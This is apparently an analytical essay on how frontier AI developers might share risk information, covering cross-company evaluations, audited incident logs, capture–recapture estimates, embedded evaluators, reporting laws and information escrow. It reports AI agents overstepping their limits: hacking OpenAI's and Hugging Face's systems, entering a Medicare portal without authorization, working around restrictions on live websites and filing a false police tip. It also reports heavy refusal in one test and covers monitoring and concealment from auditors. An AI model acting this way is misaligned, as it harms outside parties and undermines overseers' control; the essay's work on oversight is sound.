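| 10 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | no deal | 0 |

The deal in the last row should fail, because the tenant would cause 100 million in expected losses to get something worth 45 million. The outcome is *ex post efficient*, which means that even someone who knew all the private facts could not make one side better off without making the other worse off. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a "folk theorem", a game theory result showing how wide a range of outcomes can be stable. They give conditions under which conditional disclosure supports efficient outcomes without a third-party mediator. They also show how computer programs acting for the players could carry out the scheme, with no player able to gain more than a tiny amount by switching to another program.

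Each side has to make its commitments conditional on the other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided promise leads both players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal is each player's better choice whatever the other does. But the paper objects that DiGiovanni and Clifton's method requires players to reveal their source code, which may be impractical.

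That is a serious problem for companies, because OpenAI cannot read Anthropic's future decisions the way one program can read another's code. A contract is the nearest substitute, but it deters a partner from misusing information only if somebody can detect the misuse, and it cannot make an engineer forget a rival's security file after reading it. The two sides also have to agree in advance on how to split the gains. I expect the split to cause as much trouble as the secrecy, since the theorem allows many efficient outcomes and each company will prefer a different one.

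### The tests of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried a simple form of mutual disclosure. In June and early July 2025 they ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's account, and OpenAI (2025) published a companion report.

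Each company used the other's public API, the interface that connects paying customers' software to a model. Each also relaxed some of its external safety filters, which would otherwise have blocked the tests.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| What the tests covered | Help with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, ability to evade oversight | Obeying the right instructions in a conflict, resistance to jailbreaks, made-up facts, scheming |
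| Better results | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Claude models or better overall | Claude matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best models at protecting secret instructions |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with simulated requests about drugs and terrorist attacks | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 percent of questions in the tests for made-up facts |

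Each company tested the other's models, so neither could repeat the tests on its own models and report only the passes. They did exchange results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Their access to each other's models was unequal, however. OpenAI quoted long passages of Claude's private reasoning, while Anthropic could not use tests that rely on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

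Testing an unfamiliar model also caused errors. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6 percent of all transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its test software for Claude. A developer could fairly object if a pool based its charges on results like these.

The companies gave up little by disclosing in this case. The models were already on sale, so a customer could have run many of the same tests, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. Neither company learned anything from the exercise about the other's unreported incidents, security or training data. The exercise shows that rivals will disclose when they give up little and both do it together, which is encouraging but far from a test of unraveling. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot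 of organizing and testers often know the other company's models less well.

Even then, there was fear that a rival would exploit access. Shortly before GPT-5's release, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools, violating terms that forbid customers to build competing products with them.

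### The agreement of 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information reported on a more formal arrangement in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the two companies and their lawyers had worked earlier in the year on a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

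Nobody has publicly established what happened next. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* attributes the story to one person with direct knowledge of the talks and says it is unclear whether the companies completed the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Both companies declined to comment. Mint described the negotiations as still under way. The claim that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons" comes from a podcast, *The AI Daily Brief*. Ehsan (2026) repeated the claim in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* and offered his own explanations.

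Ehsan suggests that mutual testing would show a rival a model's abilities and weak points. He also mentions *distillation*, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Both worries are plausible in general but fit this agreement poorly, because the testers would have used models that any customer can already query, and the promise not to keep data would have addressed distillation, at least on paper. Another possible reason is that cooperation between leading companies could break antitrust law, a worry raised by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. No reporting connects any of these to what happened to the deal.

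The agreement excluded unreleased models, so developers seem most willing to let partners test the models those partners already know the most about. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent spent four days hacking OpenAI's own systems and those of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic would have had no right to test that agent even if it and OpenAI had both signed the agreement.

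### When a warning becomes evidence

Ehsan's remaining explanation is liability. If a rival warns a developer in writing that its model is dangerous, and the developer releases it anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court to show that the developer knew of the risk. Elon Musk, who proposed in September 2026 that AI companies review each other's models before release, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". He meant that the reviews would work because a company would hesitate to ignore a warning, but a company lawyer could see the same liability as a reason never to ask for one. Ehsan argues that the first company to agree to testing acquires a paper trail, which a company that stays out avoids.

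Ehsan proposes a rule that binds everyone, so that no company could avoid a paper trail by staying out. This would remove the penalty for going first. But he notes that compulsory testing raises the fixed cost of releasing a model, which large companies absorb more easily than small ones, and that two dominant companies certifying each other could keep competitors out without making anyone much safer.

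Silence also gives a developer less legal protection than the liability argument implies, because the developer's own staff write down what they find and a court may be able to demand those records too. An outside warning adds the most legal risk when it concerns a hazard the developer had missed, which is also when it is most useful. Both companies accepted published criticism of their models in 2025, so the fear of creating written evidence did not stop them then.

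Liability also differs from an auditor's fee in that it probably grows with the danger. Suppose disclosure adds liability equal to 70 percent of each developer's exposure, or 7, 28 and 70 million dollars. The average is 35 million, the same as the flat cost in the earlier example. A developer with an exposure of 40 million now pays 68 million if it discloses and 70 million if it stays silent alongside the riskiest developer, so it discloses and the unraveling is complete. A cost that falls mainly on dangerous developers gives safe ones less reason to stay silent.

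### Disclosure in a race

Developers that race each other can also become more reckless when they learn more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) reaches this conclusion with a model in which teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

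Take two teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and suppose that each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Solving the model for different states of knowledge gives these results:

| What each team knows | What it does | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | Chooses full safety | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Sets its safety at half its capability | 33% |
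| Both capabilities | The leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's gains little by cutting safety, since a small cut will rarely decide the race. When both capabilities are known, the leader must assume that the other team will drop all precautions to catch up, so it can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent, while a lead of 1 or more removes the danger. Disclosure is therefore harmful when it reveals a close race, and harmless or even reassuring when it reveals a wide gap.

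Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also studied private information in technology races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe that work as an analysis of how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. They observe that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model make their decisions once and for all, an assumption Fudenberg and Koh drop in their own model.

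In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Starting level with each other and with safety research, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if the effective rate of disaster from racing is greater than

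(1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, pacing is better for both firms if the disaster rate under racing is above 0.1, or roughly one chance in ten per year if the model's unit of time is a year. Each firm may still be tempted to race while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the two patterns, only racing can last when the risk is low, both can last when it is intermediate, and only pacing can last when it is high.

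They then let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can speed up in secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. More information about capabilities therefore makes this race safer, which is the opposite of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result. The results differ because a team in a single sprint uses the information to decide how much safety to give up, while firms in a long race can use it to catch a partner that breaks an understanding and respond before the lead grows. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the long race seems to describe them better, at least until one company believes that the next model will decide the race.

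*Racing to Ruin* (2026) supports the case for openness when risk is high. In its model, when the danger is large enough, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping its rivals will give up first.

These models concern capability and don't deal directly with the hidden risks that partners most need to know about. A developer can in principle report a break-in or a contaminated dataset without revealing how strong its next AI model is. News about capability is also open to manipulation. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons earlier economists found for firms to announce their progress, including signaling strength and scaring cautious competitors out of the race.

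In practice, it is difficult to disclose a model's hazards without revealing its capabilities. For example, a test report that shows how a model broke out of its sandbox also shows competitors how capable the model is. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

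## Audited records of incidents and losses

Partners can estimate a developer's exposure without seeing everything an evaluator sees. They mostly need its *loss record*, a dated log of incidents, near misses and the harm or cost that followed. But the developer writes the log and decides what goes into it, so it is only the developer's own account until an outsider has checked it.

### What a usable record contains

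Counts of AI incidents in 2026 range from a handful to tens of thousands. In July Anthropic reported three break-ins by Claude models. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had overstepped acceptable bounds. These figures cover different companies and periods, but much of the gap probably comes from what each source counts as an incident.

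A record has to start with a definition of a reportable event that two people would apply in the same way. "An action by a model on a computer system it was not authorized to use" is a better definition than "serious safety issue", which is open to interpretation, because an engineer can check the action against a list of permissions. Each entry also needs a severity grade based on facts. A simple scale could separate attempts that a safeguard blocked, actions that reached an outside system without doing harm, reversible harm, and irreversible harm.

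Near misses belong in the log because big losses are rare. Partners would need to see a developer go 29 years without a billion-dollar loss to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a 10 percent annual chance of one (0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05). Near misses accumulate faster. On 20 September 2026, according to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Partners learn more about a company's controls from an event like that than from a year without incidents. But a company that looks harder for near misses finds more of them, so a rising count can mean worse models or better monitoring.

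The cost of an incident should include losses to customers and outsiders as well as the company's own expenses. Early figures are estimates because lawsuits can take years. The log should keep each old estimate beside its revision.

Every entry should record when the event happened, when the company noticed it, and when it told anyone outside. If incidents take two months to surface, the latest two months of the log will look safer than they were. Insurers handle this problem by setting money aside for losses that have happened but that nobody has reported yet.

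Finally, the record needs to include a measure of activity, such as the hours agents worked, so that incident rates can be compared. Suppose that in one year developer X logs 60 incidents over 30 million agent hours, while developer Y logs 20 over 4 million. X has three times as many incidents as Y, but its rate is two per million hours, compared with five for Y.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest disclosures that could supply such a denominator. They want developers to report how much of their internal computing goes to running internally deployed models, for example in GPU-hours or tokens, and how long those models work without human steering. They accept that such figures could reveal a company's strategy or push rivals to speed up, and suggest publishing normalized summaries instead. An incident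 rate also protects this information, because a partner that learns Y's rate cannot work out how many hours Y's agents work.

### Scope, access and sampling

An audit starts with an agreement on scope, and a badly chosen scope can make the audit useless. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors easily end up examining what is simplest to inspect instead of what carries the most risk. One result is "portfolio blindness", where an audit correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it. The scope for a loss record should cover every model the company runs, released or not, over a fixed period.

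The auditor then needs the records behind the log, such as transcripts of agents' actions, security alerts, customer complaints and legal claims. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide. This makes the unraveling argument a professional rule, which should work even when partners depend on the company too heavily to punish its silence themselves.

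Auditors can trace a sample of log entries back to the raw material to check whether the entries are accurate. They can also sample raw transcripts to check whether the incidents in them were logged. The auditor has to choose the sample, and the logs have to be tamper-evident so that the company cannot edit them undetected before the audit.

The main obstacle is the volume of records. If one transcript in 10,000 contains an incident, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one, and needs to read about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. Auditors therefore let AI do much of the reading, with mixed results. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged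 in their report that the volume of material had forced them to delegate heavily to AI agents with much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Interviews help the auditor decide where to look. An engineer may remember an episode that colleagues agreed not to call an incident. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Interviews lose much of this value if the company chooses the interviewees. For the highest levels of assurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes protected whistleblower channels and bounties.

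### Estimating what nobody logged

An auditor can estimate how many incidents are missing from a log with a method that biologists use to count fish, called capture–recapture. Suppose a company's log lists 60 incidents in a year. The auditor searches the raw material without looking at the log and finds 40 incidents, 24 of which turn out to be in the log too. The auditor has therefore found 24 of the 60 logged incidents, or 40 percent. If the search was equally good at finding incidents that the company never logged, then the auditor's 40 incidents are 40 percent of all of them, and the total is

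60 × 40 / 24 = 100.

The company and the auditor together know of 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 incidents, so about 24 of the estimated 100 remain unknown to both. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the total a 95 percent range of roughly 80 to 120. If the auditor also misses six of the 24 matches because the two records use different names for the same incident, the overlap falls to 18 and the estimated total rises to 133.

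The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an incident's absence from the log makes it neither easier nor harder for the auditor to find. Concealment breaks this assumption. A company that keeps an incident out of its log has every reason to keep it away from the auditor as well. The auditor found 16 unlogged incidents, and what they imply depends on how hard unlogged incidents were to find:

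| Auditor's chance of finding an unlogged incident | Unlogged incidents implied | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 80 |
| 40% (same as for logged incidents) | 40 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 140 |
| 10% | 160 | 220 |

The auditor sees the same three numbers, 60, 40 and 24, in every row, so the calculation can't reveal the concealment. If the company has destroyed every trace of some incidents, the auditor has no chance of finding them, and no formula can account for them.

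The two sides' findings can also fail to be independent when nobody is hiding anything, because both sides are more likely to find spectacular incidents than dull ones. This again makes the estimated total too low. Making a separate estimate for each level of severity helps. To guard against concealment, an auditor does better with records that the company does not control, such as the security logs of outside organizations whose systems its agents entered.

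### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the log is complete and contains no incidents at all. A *model-month* is one model in use for one month, so 25 models running for a year make 300 model-months. If each model-month carries the same independent chance *p* of an incident, the chance of 300 clean ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record still allows at 95 percent confidence:

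(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.00994, or about 1 percent a month.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean periods gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". The true rate may be far lower, but the record cannot rule out 1 percent a month, which would give one model an 11 percent chance of an incident in a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent a month would take about 3,000 clean model-months.

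A clean record is weaker evidence when the log is incomplete. If the log catches only 60 percent of incidents, as in the capture–recapture example, the same clean record is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.7 percent a month. Models built on one base model may also share a flaw, so 25 of them may not provide 25 independent pieces of evidence. And frontier developers replace their models every few months, so much of any long record describes systems they no longer run.

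### Opinion, redaction and publication

After the tests, the auditor gives an opinion. For the company with 60 logged incidents, the opinion might be that the log probably contains between half and three quarters of the year's reportable incidents, provided that the company hid nothing from the search. Such an opinion goes out of date quickly, because giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter changes the risk even if the model itself stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. It also recommends letting companies correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions.

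When a company asks for redactions, an evaluator can tell readers how much the missing passages matter. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A company's public account can also differ in emphasis from its private one. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. The public statement was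 defensible, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the figure was below two, and only someone with both versions could notice the difference.

The auditor can publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board. A pool's members will want more detail than the public gets, because they bear some of the losses and the record affects what each should pay.

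### Four levels of assurance

How much a partner can rely on an audit depends on how deeply the auditor investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels and describes its own cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an API; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
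| 2, moderate | At least several months; samples of logs, records of past incidents, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Long-running concealment; problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
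| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described level 3 as at least very difficult and level 4 as infeasible, though heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 possible in late 2027.

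Auditors first get access to a company's loss record at level 2, where the company gives them information on previous incidents. But level 2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and capture–recapture depends on the same assumption. An estimate of 100 incidents from a level 2 audit would therefore help detect carelessness but would do little to detect fraud. A level 3 audit, if it worked, would be cheap relative to an exposure of a few hundred million dollars.

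### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. All four evaluate AI models or study how the models work internally.

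| Evaluator and host | Task | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Material from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
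| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developer's controls; six people, four months | Selected models; staff whom OpenAI has authorized | Two reports; what staff tell Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Subject to redaction; nothing about internal-only models |
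| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

The six METR employees working at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks but admits that the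 comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Nightingale researchers, these limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards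 for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The bigger gap for an audited loss record is in the assessors' tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyze internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had agreed to a narrower scope than METR proposed. Of the five arrangements, only METR's at Anthropic clearly covers incidents.

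Evaluators' rights to publish have improved quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By November, Apollo and Transluce had won the right to tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions had affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. Partners can act on such disclosures, because a statement that Apollo could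 not answer a question for lack of access is close to the adverse inference that auditors elsewhere draw.

### Who pays the evaluator

The companies choose their own evaluators, and experts quoted by NDTV consider this a threat to independence. Financial ties are also a concern. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends it equipment and desks. thezvi thought Goodfire's work looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

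The strongest disagreement is over Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this work as an advantage because it has shown Accenture how organizations use AI in practice. A skeptic would answer that alarming findings about Claude could reduce Accenture's sales.

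Anthropic's criteria, published a month later, require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic for survival, but a shared billion-dollar program is still a commercial tie, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. The practical case for using Accenture is that nonprofits such as METR have far too few people to audit every frontier developer at level 2 or above. But in October Accenture's partnership was still at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's, so the evaluator with commercial ties had less freedom to publish bad news.

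*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts for-profit auditors but would make them disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditor and developer. At level 3, it requires that someone other than the audited company fund the audit. A pool could do this fairly easily by having its members pay into a common audit budget and assigning the auditors itself. The partners who stand to lose from a hidden incident would then choose who looks for it.

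### What the records of 2026 caught, and how late

OpenAI's incidents became public out of order. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, and outside investigators had published their findings by August. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a portal for Australia's Medicare statistics, but this became public only when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on 23 September. Anyone who relied on the public record in August would have missed the June incident.

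Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Australian government called the disclosure inadequate. The two public dates alone don't show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion or slow to report it. Partners would want to know which, because slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow reporting means the company held back information they needed.

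Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

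The false tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam, but an auditor could easily miss such an incident for the same reason. In the police's own records, the tip would have looked like any other spam. A search of outside victims' logs would probably not have turned it up, so Anthropic had to find it in its own transcripts.

California's figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI is harder to use. It is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the state has a reason to count generously because it wants to show an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. Even if a court accepted the number, partners could not use it in the capture–recapture formula without knowing how many of the 80 were already in OpenAI's log. Finding all of them there would suggest that OpenAI records its incidents well but tells few people about them, whereas finding hardly any would suggest that the log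 misses many incidents.

### Duties to report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

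These deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so a developer with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still report months after the event. SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly, as those involving death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. This definition excludes the false police tip and most near misses.

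According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU code requires a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models. Neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers must provide, so they don't guarantee the measure of activity needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

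Australia may go further, as its government announced plans on 10 November 2026 for a law that would make frontier AI companies report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluations. A government review of the Medicare intrusion also recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Such protections would weaken the argument for keeping quiet to avoid liability. Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement does not address limits on how others may use what a company reports.

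In the looser White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, leading AI companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Giving six people office space and company laptops would satisfy that pledge, and it seems that six weeks of supervised access would too. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors. thezvi found the claim plausible but noted that it fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September.

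### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

An industry body could give all these records a common format. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices US brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

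On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House had by then drafted an order for a public–private regulator, but the effort had stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) also describes the companies as turning to their own body after first seeking federal oversight.

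According to 李, the authority would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents and create a system for accrediting auditors, two tasks that bear directly on loss records. Common rules would let partners compare one developer's 60 incidents with another's 20. The authority would also work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments and support outside testing before release. The planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself, alongside the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

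The comparison with FINRA is weak without government oversight, because FINRA answers to a regulator that can overrule it, while this authority would answer mainly to the companies whose incidents it collects. Critics also fear that it could shut out competitors, particularly developers of open models. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. The field is also small. The shortlist of possible leaders included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a potential scientific adviser, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on it. If Barnes took the job, she would be advising the authority that accredits auditors while heading an auditor herself.

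The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December. The authority's membership rules were still undecided when the plan became public, and the planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be included in the first round of assessments.

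## Third-party escrow of risk information

Until common reporting rules exist, a developer that finds something worrying has to choose between telling its rivals and keeping quiet. An *information escrow* lets it instead give the information to a third party, which keeps it confidential and releases it only under conditions that everyone agreed to beforehand.

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) develops the idea mainly for sexual harassment at universities. Many victims would support someone else's complaint but won't make the first one, because a lone accuser is easy to discredit and may face retaliation. Some are unsure whether what happened to them was harassment until they learn that others objected to the same behavior.

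Developers can face both problems. A company that publicly accuses a data supplier of selling poisoned text risks a lawsuit and reveals to its customers that its models may have trained on that text. The company may also doubt that it has anything to report, since one batch of strange documents may be an accident.

### From deposit to release

An escrow works in five steps:

1. Deposit. The developer sends the holder a report that names the supplier, system or company concerned and includes the evidence. Ayres and Unkovic suggest a form that asks what an investigator would later want to know, such as exact dates.
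2. Check. The holder confirms that the report comes from a real member and has enough substance to count. Ayres and Unkovic considered a holder that merely compares names and never reads the reports, but rejected it because reports made in bad faith could then set off a release. For technical reports, the holder could ask an auditor to check the evidence.
3. Sealing. The holder dates the report and locks it away. Nobody else learns that it exists, including whoever it accuses. Ayres and Unkovic would let a depositor ask for release at any time, but would tentatively bar it from withdrawing the report for a year or two.
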